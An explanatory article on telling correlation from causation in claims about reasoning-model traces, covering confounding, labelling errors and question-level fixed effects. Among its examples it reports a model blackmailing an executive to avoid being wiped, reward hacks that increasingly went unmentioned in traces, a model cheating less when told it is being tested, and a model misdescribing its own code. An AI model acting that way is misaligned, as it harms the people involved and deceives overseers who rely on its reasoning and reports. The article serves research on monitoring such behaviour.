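# Correlation and causation in claims about what drives a reasoning model's behaviour

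## What it means for part of a reasoning trace to cause a behaviour

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Because traces are in ordinary language, people read them to find the reasons behind a model's behaviour. Many published claims link a particular word or idea in the trace to what the model does next, for example that "Wait" makes a maths answer more likely to be right, that talk of survival leads to blackmail, or that the sentence "this is a test" makes a model behave well. Each claim is that a trace feature (any property of the trace that someone can label or count) causes an outcome (what the model finally does), but often the only evidence is that the two occur together.

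### One prompt, many traces

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one, the token joins the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, split the probability of a whole run into two factors. With Q for the question, C for the trace and A for the answer, and leaving out the fixed instructions:

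p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | C, Q)

Each factor is a product of one-token probabilities. The second factor, p(A | C, Q), depends on the trace as an input, so the trace can affect the answer. It would have little effect if p(A | C, Q) were nearly the same for every trace the model is likely to write.

The sampling also means that a prompt has a distribution of traces. Each complete run, including its trace and outcome, is called a rollout. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of a set of prompts asking whether to interview a job candidate. On the eight prompts they kept because the answers varied, "yes" came up 46.3% of the time on average. One rollout of such a prompt would give a verdict with reasons, and the next might well give the opposite verdict, also with reasons. Macar and colleagues conclude that a single trace is not enough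 to support a causal claim.

### Four ways a feature and an outcome can go together

Suppose traces that contain "Wait" end in wrong answers more often than traces that don't. At least four causal graphs would produce that pattern. (An arrow runs from cause to effect.)

"Wait" → answer

Here the word changes the text that follows, which changes the answer. Text in a trace can have this kind of effect. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers replaced the trace of a model that reasons about a scene before navigating, but kept the images, instructions and model weights the same. The model's F1 score on navigation decisions, a standard accuracy measure, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The path it plotted changed much less, with the average error rising from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The experiment tested the trace as a whole, so it doesn't show which part caused these changes.

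"Wait" ← prompt → answer

A prompt can affect both whether a word appears in the reasoning trace and which answer the model gives. Macar and colleagues found "Wait" 30% less often when a multiple-choice question came with a hint about the answer. Hints also make models more likely to choose the hinted option. If runs with and without hints are pooled, "Wait" will therefore be associated with fewer hinted answers, even if the word has no effect on the answer.

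Difficulty works the same way. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) labelled 723,200 traces from a small Qwen model for changes of strategy partway through, of the kind signalled by phrases like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". Traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one. Much of that gap comes from the mix of tasks. By their figures, about 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles, against 41% of the rest, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles with or without a shift. Within the maths problems, the raw gap was 18.4 percentage points, and it shrank to 8.3 when they compared traces on the same problem.

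"Wait" ← reasoning so far → answer

Holding the problem fixed isn't enough to show what the word causes, because two traces on the same problem can already differ before the word appears. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prefixes (the part of a trace before a chosen point) that differed only in one planted arithmetic error, and let models continue them. In the final version of one OLMo-3 model, "wait" followed 73.7% of the prefixes with an error and 25.4% of the clean ones. Because the experimenters planted the errors, this difference shows that an error makes "wait" more likely. An error presumably also makes a wrong answer more likely.

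The common cause may not be visible in the text. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's activations just before "wait" that raise or lower the word's probability. When the researchers manipulated these features, many also produced different kinds of reasoning, such as starting over or double-checking. But the model computes its internal state from the prompt and the tokens so far, so an experimenter who holds these fixed also holds the state fixed. Whether "Wait" comes next then depends only on the random draw.

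"Wait" ← settled answer → final answer

The last graph is strictly a special case of the one before, since a settled answer would be part of the same internal state. It is listed separately because the answer shapes the text, which reverses the usual reading. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answer from partial traces. They compared these with a second language model that read only the text. On fairly easy recall questions, the probes predicted the answer well from the start of the trace, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the two rose more nearly together. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could in some cases decode a model's choice to call a tool before the model had written any reasoning.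 Pushing the activations along the decoded direction flipped the behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

A decodable answer proves less than it seems to, according to Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. On a synthetic puzzle, just before the trace named a wrong candidate, their probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. One token before the trace wrote its conclusion, the final-answer probe's accuracy rose to 85.7%. A probe can thus detect the word about to appear even when there is no settled choice behind it. However, when Han and colleagues used a different readout method on a Qwen model answering general-knowledge questions, the final answer was far easier to decode than the next mention. That setting is closer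 to the one Boppana and colleagues studied, and they had also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, with similar results. Their finding about easy questions therefore looks fairly safe by either method.

The same word can belong to different causal graphs within a single trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) located the point where the probability of the answer jumps and sorted each "wait" by whether it came before or after. The word tends to open a reconsideration before the jump and to introduce a check or a restatement after it, so a plain count of "wait" combines the two uses.

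A model can also follow different causal graphs on different tasks. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) intervened separately on the instruction and on the trace. When they corrupted the numbers in GPT-3.5's traces on school maths problems, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. On long addition, corrupting the numbers lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction lowered it to 22.8%. In 10 of their 24 pairings of model and task, both the instruction and the trace influenced the answer. These proportions describe models that are now old, but the dependence on the task fits what Boppana and colleagues found in much newer ones.

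### The causal effect and the observed difference

Take a prefix, and let Y be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write Y(1) for the outcome if "Wait" comes next and Y(0) for the outcome if it doesn't. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and any one rollout reveals only one of them. The average causal effect of the word is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over some stated population of prefixes. Both terms cover the same prefixes. The observed difference,

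E[Y | "Wait"] − E[Y | no "Wait"]

compares two different groups of traces, the ones that happened to contain the word and the ones that happened not to.

Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which some of twenty Greek gods receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all twenty had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so its average effect is zero. Yet the operation is associated with death, because 7 of the 13 who have it die, against 3 of the 7 who don't. Each patient's outcome under each treatment is fixed in advance in this example, but the book also describes a version with chance, where Zeus has a 90% risk of dying with the transplant and a 10% risk without it. The version with chance fits language models, since a prefix has one probability of ending in a right answer after "Wait" and another without it. An experimenter can rerun the same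 prefix a thousand times each way, which is impossible with a patient, and so can estimate the effect for that one prefix as well as the average over many.

The observed difference equals the following sum:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | "Wait"] + ( E[Y(0) | "Wait"] − E[Y(0) | no "Wait"] )

The first term is the causal effect of "Wait" in the traces that contain it. The bracket is the difference that would exist between the two groups even if no trace contained "Wait".

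That second part can outweigh the first. Suppose half of all prefixes contain an error, and "Wait" follows at the rates Kou and colleagues measured, 73.7% after an error and 25.4% otherwise. Suppose also, using invented accuracies, that after an error the model recovers 20% of the time without "Wait" and 40% with it, and that after clean work it is right 90% of the time either way. "Wait" then never lowers accuracy, and raises it by 10 points on average. But traces with "Wait" are right 53% of the time and traces without it 72%, a 19-point gap that arises only because "Wait" appears more often after errors.

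Something similar may explain the contrast in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results. Spontaneous shifts went with lower accuracy in maths, but when the researchers ran each problem again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The rise doesn't measure the effect of spontaneous shifts, because those arise inside a trace, whereas the rerun is a second attempt on request, which might help even with a different sentence added. Hernán and Robins call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. The effect of "Wait" isn't well defined until someone specifies which "Wait" is meant, where it is put and by whom.

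### Confounders, mediators, necessity and sufficiency

A confounder influences both the feature and the outcome, as when an arithmetic slip prompts the model to write "Wait" and also makes its answer wrong. A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If "Wait" leads to a recheck and the recheck corrects the answer, the recheck is the mediator. The total effect of "Wait" is the change in accuracy when the experimenter inserts the word and lets the model write everything after it freely. The direct effect is the change that remains when the experimenter also keeps the later text the same, by pasting an identical recheck into the versions with and without "Wait". This direct effect is probably small, because the word has so little content of its own.

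Fixing a mediator means setting its value, not selecting cases in which it happens to take that value. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, warns that such selection can create spurious associations. Suppose an experimenter inserts "Wait" at random and then looks only at rollouts that contain a recheck. A recheck can come from the inserted word or from a glaring mistake. Among these rollouts, the ones without "Wait" will contain more glaring mistakes and more wrong answers, so the word will seem to help directly even if it has no direct effect.

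Removing part of a reasoning trace tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. "Wait" is necessary at a given point to the extent that accuracy drops when an experimenter blocks the word and leaves the earlier text unchanged. It is sufficient to the extent that inserting it into a trace headed for a wrong answer produces a right one. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) tests necessity with a method called NoWait, which blocks "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words during generation, and reports more efficient reasoning with an acceptable loss of performance. Kou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised one 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.8% to 91.4% on a set of 500 maths problems, and that the trained model wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. High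 accuracy therefore doesn't require the word, though a model that has already acquired the habit might still depend on it.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turn both ideas into formulas for a reasoning step. Let y* be the answer the model gives after its full trace:

necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

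sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

The researchers average the absolute values of the two. For Kimi-K2.6, a very large recent model, over 30% of steps on a maths benchmark scored 0.005 or less. They alter the text by making small changes to numbers, and they ask for the answer immediately after the step. This method suits calculations, but a bare "Wait" has no number to change and can affect the answer only through the text it leads to, which the procedure cuts off. A low score would therefore be weak evidence about the word's total effect.

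### Causal role and faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace accurately describes how the outcome came about. Macar and colleagues are right to distinguish the claim that a piece of text changed the answer from the claim that it explains the answer, since the two are easy to confuse.

Text in a trace can change an outcome without explaining it. Many experiments corrupt a trace and check whether the answer changes, and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) attributes much of that sensitivity to answers written out in the trace, which the model copies. The written answer is then a cause, but the steps before it may explain nothing. The navigation researchers had similar concerns about copied phrases such as "turn right". They tried traces that were plausible but wrong, saw a collapse of similar size, and concluded that the model follows the reasoning's conclusion. But a model can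 follow a stated conclusion without using the steps that lead to it. Esakkiraja and colleagues provide a clearer example of bad explanation. After they flipped a model's decision, the trace often contained reasons for the new choice, even though their intervention had caused it.

A sentence can also describe the cause of an answer accurately without affecting the answer. Given a multiple-choice question about capitals, a model might write that Canberra is the capital of Australia and so the answer is B. That could be a true account of why it answers B, yet deleting the sentence might change nothing, because the same stored fact would produce the answer without it. A low causal score therefore doesn't show that a sentence is false. When Macar and colleagues report that sentences about self-preservation barely affect whether a model goes on to blackmail, they show that writing those sentences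 matters little. Their result leaves open whether a motive of that kind affects the model by another route.

A sentence in a reasoning trace can be informative even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. For example, "wait" is evidence of a mistake in the preceding lines even if writing it doesn't help the model fix the mistake. How strong that evidence is depends on the model's training. Before reinforcement learning, the OLMo-3 model that Kou and colleagues tested wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the prefixes with a planted error and 19.9% of those without one. Training raised both rates, so the model flagged more errors but also raised more false alarms.

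## Stating the claim and measuring the feature

The claim that talk of survival drives blackmail comes from a scenario in which a model, working as a company's email agent, learns that the company will wipe it at 5pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models write that they must survive, then threaten to expose the affair. "Talk of survival" could mean at least four things, and each needs a different experiment.

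### Words, ideas, internal states and habits

The claim may be that the words themselves affect the model's behaviour. An experimenter can test this by replacing "survival" with "continued operation" in the trace, leaving everything before it unchanged, and checking whether the rate of blackmail changes. Such a claim would be odd for most sentences, but less so for "Wait", where any effect probably depends on what models have learned to write after that particular token.

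More often researchers mean the idea, however the model phrases it. Resampling tests many phrasings of the idea, while an edit tests only one. The experimenter generates many continuations from the same prefix, sorts them by whether the next sentence expresses the idea in any wording, and compares the outcomes of the two groups.

A third possibility is that the words reflect an internal state, such as a representation of a threat to the model, and that this state leads to blackmail whether or not the model writes about it. Deleting the sentence wouldn't remove the state, because the model could compute it again from the emails. Researchers can test this by changing the activations directly, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did when they pushed a model towards or away from calling a tool. They also need to try a change of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance can change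 behaviour.

Finally, the claim may be that training rewarded a pattern that includes both what the model writes in its reasoning and what it does. Testing this requires training copies of the model with and without the suspected pressure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Training can also change how closely the reasoning text and the outcome are connected, so a result about one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for traces that carry information about their own output, after which the traces became more relevant to the final answer.

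### A training run that separated the words from the behaviour

Google came across a case of this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that pass the automatic check without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the model's safety report. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the traces became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

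Hacks increased as mentions of them fell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the words drove the hacking. By the end of the run, the model often didn't need to write about a hack in order to carry one out. Writing out the plan may still have helped earlier, before the model learned in training to hack without it. Google also compared a similar run with the visibility of the model's thoughts removed. Mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused them to fall in the first. Both figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

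The frequency of hacking terms may also be a poor guide to how often the model disclosed what it was doing. Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it would have mentioned about 80. The number of mentioned hacks would then have fallen by only 10%, while hacking terms fell by 61%. The model might have written about each hack more briefly, or used words that the count missed.

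Training can also produce this result without a penalty on talk of hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to hack while their traces described really solving the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from the text it would have produced before training. When Anthropic investigates misbehaviour, it treats reasoning transcripts with caution and also checks how the model's behaviour changes in similar runs or when something is removed.

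### Choosing the contrast

A causal effect is a difference between two conditions, and the claim "talk of survival raises blackmail" specifies only one. The experimenter could compare the survival sentence with no sentence, with a neutral sentence such as a remark on the order of the emails, or with an opposite sentence such as "It doesn't matter whether they wipe me."

Comparing the survival sentence with a neutral sentence can give a very different result from comparing it with its opposite. Suppose the model blackmails in 50% of rollouts after the survival sentence, 48% after the neutral one and 20% after the opposite. The comparison with the opposite gives a 30-point effect, but 28 of those points arise because the opposite sentence lowers the rate below the neutral one. The neutral sentence is the better baseline for measuring what the survival sentence adds.

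The absence of a survival sentence is hard to define because the model writes something else in its place. Macar and colleagues resample from the point where a sentence began, so they compare it with whatever other sentences the model tends to produce there. In the blackmail scenario, these might include remarks about the affair. A near-zero effect means that survival sentences lead to blackmail about as often as the alternatives do, but both could still raise the rate above what a neutral sentence would give.

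### Choosing the unit

A claim that survival talk is correlated with blackmail can be about sentences, traces, prompts or models. The sentence-level claim is about what happens after the model writes a sentence about its survival at a given point. The trace-level claim is that whole rollouts containing such a sentence end in blackmail more often than rollouts without one. Long traces have more chances to contain one. The prompt-level claim is that scenarios that produce more survival talk also produce more blackmail, and the model-level claim is the same for models. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a model trained to be candid might write about its survival constantly and never blackmail anyone.

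An experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows that telling a model about a test can affect one model much more than another. When a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of rollouts instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. The post calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment built to tempt models into cheating. Because the experiment varied the prompt, it shows that telling Fable 5.2 about a test changed its behaviour in that environment, but leaves open whether anything the model wrote in its trace made a difference.

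Even "a step in the trace" needs a definition. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the steps of reasoning traces into seventeen categories, such as forming a hypothesis or checking earlier work. They treated each paragraph as a step, and 82.2% of the paragraphs received exactly one label. When they split 100 of the traces by sentence instead, they got 1.63 times as many units and broadly the same patterns. The width of the categories affected the results more. When they merged the seventeen categories into five groups, the group for new suggestions showed no significant difference between successful and unsuccessful traces, although two of its categories, hypotheses and analogies, had shown distinct patterns.

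### Keyword lists, model judges and embeddings

A person or a program then has to decide which traces have the feature. A keyword list is easy to run, and anyone who reruns it will get the same labels. It suits a claim about words, but it mislabels traces when the claim is about an idea, such as reconsideration. A list that contains only "wait" will miss "hold on", and it will count "the passengers wait ten minutes" as a reconsideration.

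A model judge, a second language model given written instructions, can recognise an idea in unfamiliar wording. But those instructions then define the feature, and their definition may not match the name in the paper's headline. Macar and colleagues describe self-preservation sentences as normative statements about survival. They instructed their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to use that label for any statement about preventing a shutdown and for plans that emphasise self-preservation. The mismatch probably strengthens their conclusion. Plans had larger effects in their results, so counting some of them as self-preservation should have made that category look more influential, but its measured effect was still near zero.

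A third method uses an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Two sentences count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. This method needs no list of phrases, but someone has to choose a similarity threshold, and a sentence and its negation can score as similar because they share a topic. Macar and colleagues use the median similarity as their threshold when they resample. The median depends on the sentences in the sample, so the same pair could count as similar in one set and different in another.

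Whatever labelling method researchers use, they should compare a sample of its labels with careful human labels. Chen and colleagues report agreement between their judge and experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.811 when pooled over all steps, but 0.594 when averaged over categories, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. A good overall score can therefore hide poor labels for the unusual feature that a study is about. Chen and colleagues also checked that four main differences between right and wrong traces, computed from the judge's labels, fell inside the intervals computed from human labels. But all four intervals include zero, so a judge whose labels showed no difference would also have passed.

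### What labelling errors cost

Suppose half of all traces have the feature, and the outcome occurs in 60% of those and 40% of the rest, a true difference of 20 percentage points. The judge flags 80% of the traces with the feature (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the traces without it unflagged (its specificity).

Out of 100 traces, the judge flags 40 of the 50 that have the feature and 5 of the 50 that don't. So 40 of the 45 flagged traces, or 88.9%, really have it. Among the 55 unflagged traces, 10 have it, or 18.2%. The outcome rates the researcher sees are

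flagged: 0.889 × 60% + 0.111 × 40% = 57.8%

unflagged: 0.182 × 60% + 0.818 × 40% = 43.6%

The difference is about 14 points. In general, if the judge's errors don't depend on the outcome,

observed difference = true difference × [ P(feature | flagged) − P(feature | unflagged) ]

The loss is much greater when the feature is rare. If only 5% of traces have it, the same judge produces more false flags than true ones, and the 20 points shrink to 5.7. A researcher who knows the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of traces with the feature can calculate the factor in brackets and divide by it.

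A judge's errors also accumulate when it labels individual steps and the researcher counts the traces with at least one flagged step. Chen and colleagues' 931 traces from a mathematics competition contain 177,687 steps, about 191 each. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the steps without a feature, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 85% of traces of that length that lack the feature.

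The errors described so far dilute a real difference, but labelling errors can also create a false one. Suppose the feature has no effect, and half of all traces end in blackmail with or without it. The judge reads the whole trace, and a threatening email at the end makes it more likely to label earlier text as survival talk. Suppose its specificity drops from 90% to 70% in those traces, while its sensitivity stays at 80%. Then 55% of flagged traces end in blackmail, against 45% of unflagged ones, and the judge's errors produce the entire 10-point difference. The remedy is to hide the outcome from whatever labels the feature.

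The reverse problem arises when the person or model labelling the outcome reads the model's own account. While looking through Fable 5.2's rollouts, peralice at first took the grader's reports of cheating for false alarms because the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable for spotting reward hacks, and instead builds tasks containing planted hacks that a program can detect.

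### Sentences that only announce a decision

Perfect labels would still leave some features useless as explanations. In their study of résumé screening, Macar and colleagues found that traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time. Yet the sentence's causal effect was minuscule. They measured a sentence's effect as the change in the probability of an answer once the model has written it:

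effect = P(no | trace up to and including the sentence) − P(no | trace just before the sentence)

If the probability of a no is already 98.5% before the sentence, the sentence can raise it by at most 1.5 percentage points, however reliably a no follows. By contrast, remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly towards a no.

An announcement can have a large effect when the model is still undecided. If sampling then happens to produce "Therefore, the answer is no", the probability of "no" may jump from 50% to 99%. The tiny average effect suggests that this seldom happened in the résumé traces.

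Some features are even closer to the outcome. Macar and colleagues have a category for the concrete output of the reasoning, such as the subject line of a threatening email. Correlating this category with blackmail would amount to comparing the blackmail with itself. Anyone making such a claim should therefore specify how early in the trace the feature has to appear.

### A claim written out in full

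The claim "talk of survival drives blackmail" could become the following testable hypothesis. The same form can work for other claims, with their own model, feature, contrast and outcome.

> The claim applies to DeepSeek-R1-0528, sampled at temperature 0.7 in the 5pm-wipe scenario, at points in the trace before the model has proposed any plan. If the next sentence states that the model's survival matters, the model goes on to send an email threatening to reveal the affair at least 5 percentage points more often than if the next sentence is a neutral remark about the emails. Either sentence can have any wording the model would itself produce at that point, and the model writes everything after it freely. The difference is averaged over traces, with each trace counted once. One judge labels the sentence without seeing what follows, another labels the email without seeing the trace, and the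 researchers report both judges' sensitivity and specificity against human labels.

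## Separating a feature's influence from the difficulty of the prompt

Most published comparisons of traces cover hundreds of different questions. Researchers sort the traces by whether they contain a feature such as "Wait", then compare how often each group reaches the right answer. Difficulty distorts this comparison when hard questions produce both more uses of "Wait" and more wrong answers.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces on easy questions and 1,000 on hard ones:

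| Questions | Traces with "Wait" | Right | Traces without "Wait" | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 95% | 800 | 90% | +5 points |
| Hard | 800 | 35% | 200 | 30% | +5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 47% | 1,000 | 78% | −31 points |

Traces with "Wait" do 5 points better on the easy questions and 5 points better on the hard ones, yet 31 points worse overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because 80% of the traces with "Wait" answer hard questions, compared with 20% of the traces without it. If no trace had contained the word, the first group would still have been right only 42% of the time (90% on its 200 easy traces and 30% on its 800 hard ones), against 78% for the second. That 36-point gap comes entirely from the difference in question difficulty, and the 5-point gain for "Wait" narrows it to the observed 31 points.

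The remedy is to compare traces within each group of questions, then average the differences using one set of weights:

Σ P(group) × [ P(right | "Wait", group) − P(right | no "Wait", group) ] = ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5 points

This average is the causal effect of "Wait" only if, within each group, traces with and without the word are alike in everything else that affects the answer.

### Published comparisons that mix questions

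*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) claims that "over-reflection leads to incorrect responses". On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, two small DeepSeek models used more words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in wrong answers than in right ones, and accuracy fell as the count rose. But the paper also reports that the count rises with dataset complexity. If harder problems within the AIME also produce more of these words, the pattern would appear even if reflection were harmless.

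Length raises the same problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's answers to 500 maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best group, where the answers were fairly short, and 44.4% in the longest. The paper interprets an unusually long trace from this model as a sign that it is struggling. The longest group presumably contains mostly answers to hard problems, so their difficulty alone could explain the drop, though the paper's interpretation may well be right. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its best. If a model can solve nearly all the hard problems, its accuracy will stay roughly flat across the groups whatever its long traces are like.

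Groupings other than difficulty can also mislead. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), an error in a reasoning step carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time when it came early in the trace, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% when it came late. Among traces with three or four steps remaining after the error, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so late errors carried through most often. The late group contained many short traces from a set of hard reasoning tasks, where errors carried through 38.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for school maths. The researchers conclude that they would need to control for position, remaining steps and difficulty at once, and that they have too few traces to do so in fine detail.

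*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares a model's answers across languages. In languages where the model was more confident, its answers depended less on its written reasoning (a correlation of −0.97 between languages). Within a language, confidence and dependence on the reasoning were unrelated (−0.01). The paper's explanation is that something about a whole language, such as how little the model knows in it, lowers confidence and makes the model rely on its reasoning. If so, the pattern between languages is real, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that an individual answer depends more on the reasoning because the model is unsure of that answer.

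### Fixed effects and mixed models

Sorting questions into "easy" and "hard" still leaves differences within each group. When a researcher has several traces for every question, it is better to give each question its own baseline, which statisticians call a fixed effect. For trace i on question q:

right = α(q) + β × feature + error

Here "right" is 1 or 0, α(q) is the baseline for the question, and β is the difference in accuracy that goes with the feature. The same β comes from subtracting each question's average from its traces and comparing what is left:

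β = Σ (feature − question's average) × (right − question's average) / Σ (feature − question's average)²

In the example, we can treat all the easy questions as one question and all the hard ones as another. "Wait" appears in 20% of the easy traces and 80% of the hard ones. Overall, 91% of the easy traces and 34% of the hard ones are right. Each question adds 8 to the numerator and 160 to the denominator, so β is 16/320, or 5 percentage points.

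This estimate gives some questions more weight than others. A question with n traces, a share p of which have the feature, gets a weight of n × p × (1 − p). With 100 traces per question, one where "Wait" appears in half of them has a weight of 25, and one where it appears in five has a weight of 4.75. A question where every trace has the word, or none does, has a weight of zero. The result therefore mostly reflects questions where the model writes the word in some traces but not others, and the effect might be different on other questions.

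Fixed effects can also remove an apparent benefit. In the maths traces that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro labelled for changes of strategy, comparing traces on the same problem more than halved the drop in accuracy associated with a shift. On cryptic crosswords, traces with a shift were right 10.5 percentage points more often before adjustment. Adjusting for the clue and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) reduced this advantage to 3.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

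A mixed model treats the question baselines as draws from a bell curve instead of estimating each one freely:

logit P(right) = β₀ + β₁ × feature + u(q),  with u(q) ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). This regression gives steadier estimates when each question has only a few traces, because the estimate for a question with little data also draws on data from the others. But it assumes that the baselines are unrelated to the feature, which is false if the model writes "Wait" more often on hard questions. β₁ can then include some of the difference between questions. This bias shrinks as the number of traces per question grows, and a researcher can largely remove it by adding each question's average of the feature as a second predictor.

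The coefficient also takes some care to interpret, because equal gains in percentage points aren't equal on the logit scale. The rise from 90% to 95% in the example is 0.75 logits, while the rise from 30% to 35% is 0.23. A reader of a mixed model could conclude that "Wait" matters three times as much on easy questions, even though the gain in accuracy is the same.

Either kind of statistical model can include other properties of the trace. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong traces using a separate baseline for each puzzle and each model, and adjusts for trace length. Its standard errors account for the similarity between traces on the same puzzle, so 100 traces on one puzzle don't count as 100 independent pieces of evidence. On one set of puzzles, wrong traces contained more hedging words for their length than right ones, but the density of self-corrections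 didn't clearly differ. On the other set, neither difference was clear.

### Length, reviewing and failed steps across ten models

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, applied both methods on a larger scale. They took 300 competition maths questions, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set. Each of ten models wrote 16 traces per question, which gave about 8,000 traces per model. They measured three features:

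- length, in characters
- the review ratio, which is the share of the text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work instead of moving forward
- the failed-step fraction, which is the number of steps in abandoned lines of attack divided by the number of all steps

Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, labelled the reviewing text, and its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time. To measure the failed-step fraction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of steps and coloured the failed attempts.

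The researchers subtracted each question's average feature value and average correctness from the values for each trace, then correlated what remained. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since correctness doesn't vary on those. For most models, longer traces were less often right than shorter ones on the same question, as were traces with more reviewing. A higher failed-step fraction correlated with lower accuracy in all ten models, on both maths and science.

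Unlike the other models' traces, Claude 3.7's maths traces were more often right when they contained more reviewing. This may be because Claude 3.7 tends to check finished work, while the other models review mainly when something has gone wrong. The review ratio counts both kinds of reviewing together, just as a plain count of "wait" combines the two uses that *Oops, Wait* separates. Even for Claude 3.7, more failed steps went with fewer right answers.

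When Feng and colleagues repeated the analysis within each difficulty level, the maths correlations were most consistent at the three hardest levels. On easier questions the results were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models were more accurate when their traces were longer or contained more reviewing. On science questions, the correlation with accuracy persisted within difficulty levels more consistently for length than for the review ratio. Wherever the failed-step fraction had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy, a higher fraction went with lower accuracy.

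Feng and colleagues suggest that models can solve an easy question by many routes, which would weaken any link between the form of a trace and its success. Sample size probably contributes too, because the easy levels have fewer usable traces, which makes a correlation of the same size harder to detect. Each maths level began with 800 traces per model, but models get most of the easiest questions right every time. Dropping those questions left fewer than 100 traces at the easiest level, and they omitted that level.

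Their mixed model gave results with the same signs wherever the correlations were significant, and they describe this as a second line of evidence. It shows that the result doesn't depend on one statistical method. However, both methods use the same traces and adjust for the question, so anything that differs between traces on the same question could bias both.

Temperature is one such factor. For nine of the models, the 16 traces came from four temperatures. If a higher temperature makes traces longer and mistakes more likely, length and accuracy would be linked within a question even if neither affected the other. Claude 3.7 allows only one temperature, so its results don't have this problem. Using a separate baseline for each combination of question and temperature would remove the problem for the other models.

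Another weakness of the failed-step fraction is that Claude 3.7 read each whole trace, including the model's final answer, when it drew the diagrams. It wasn't given the correct answers, but if it sometimes identified an answer as wrong, it may have been more likely to mark the steps leading there as failures. Feng and colleagues point out that it can colour every step as successful in a trace with a wrong answer, even when it can identify the answer as wrong. The colours therefore don't depend only on whether the answer is right, but ruling out a bias would require a labeller that isn't shown the ending.

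### Length and difficulty

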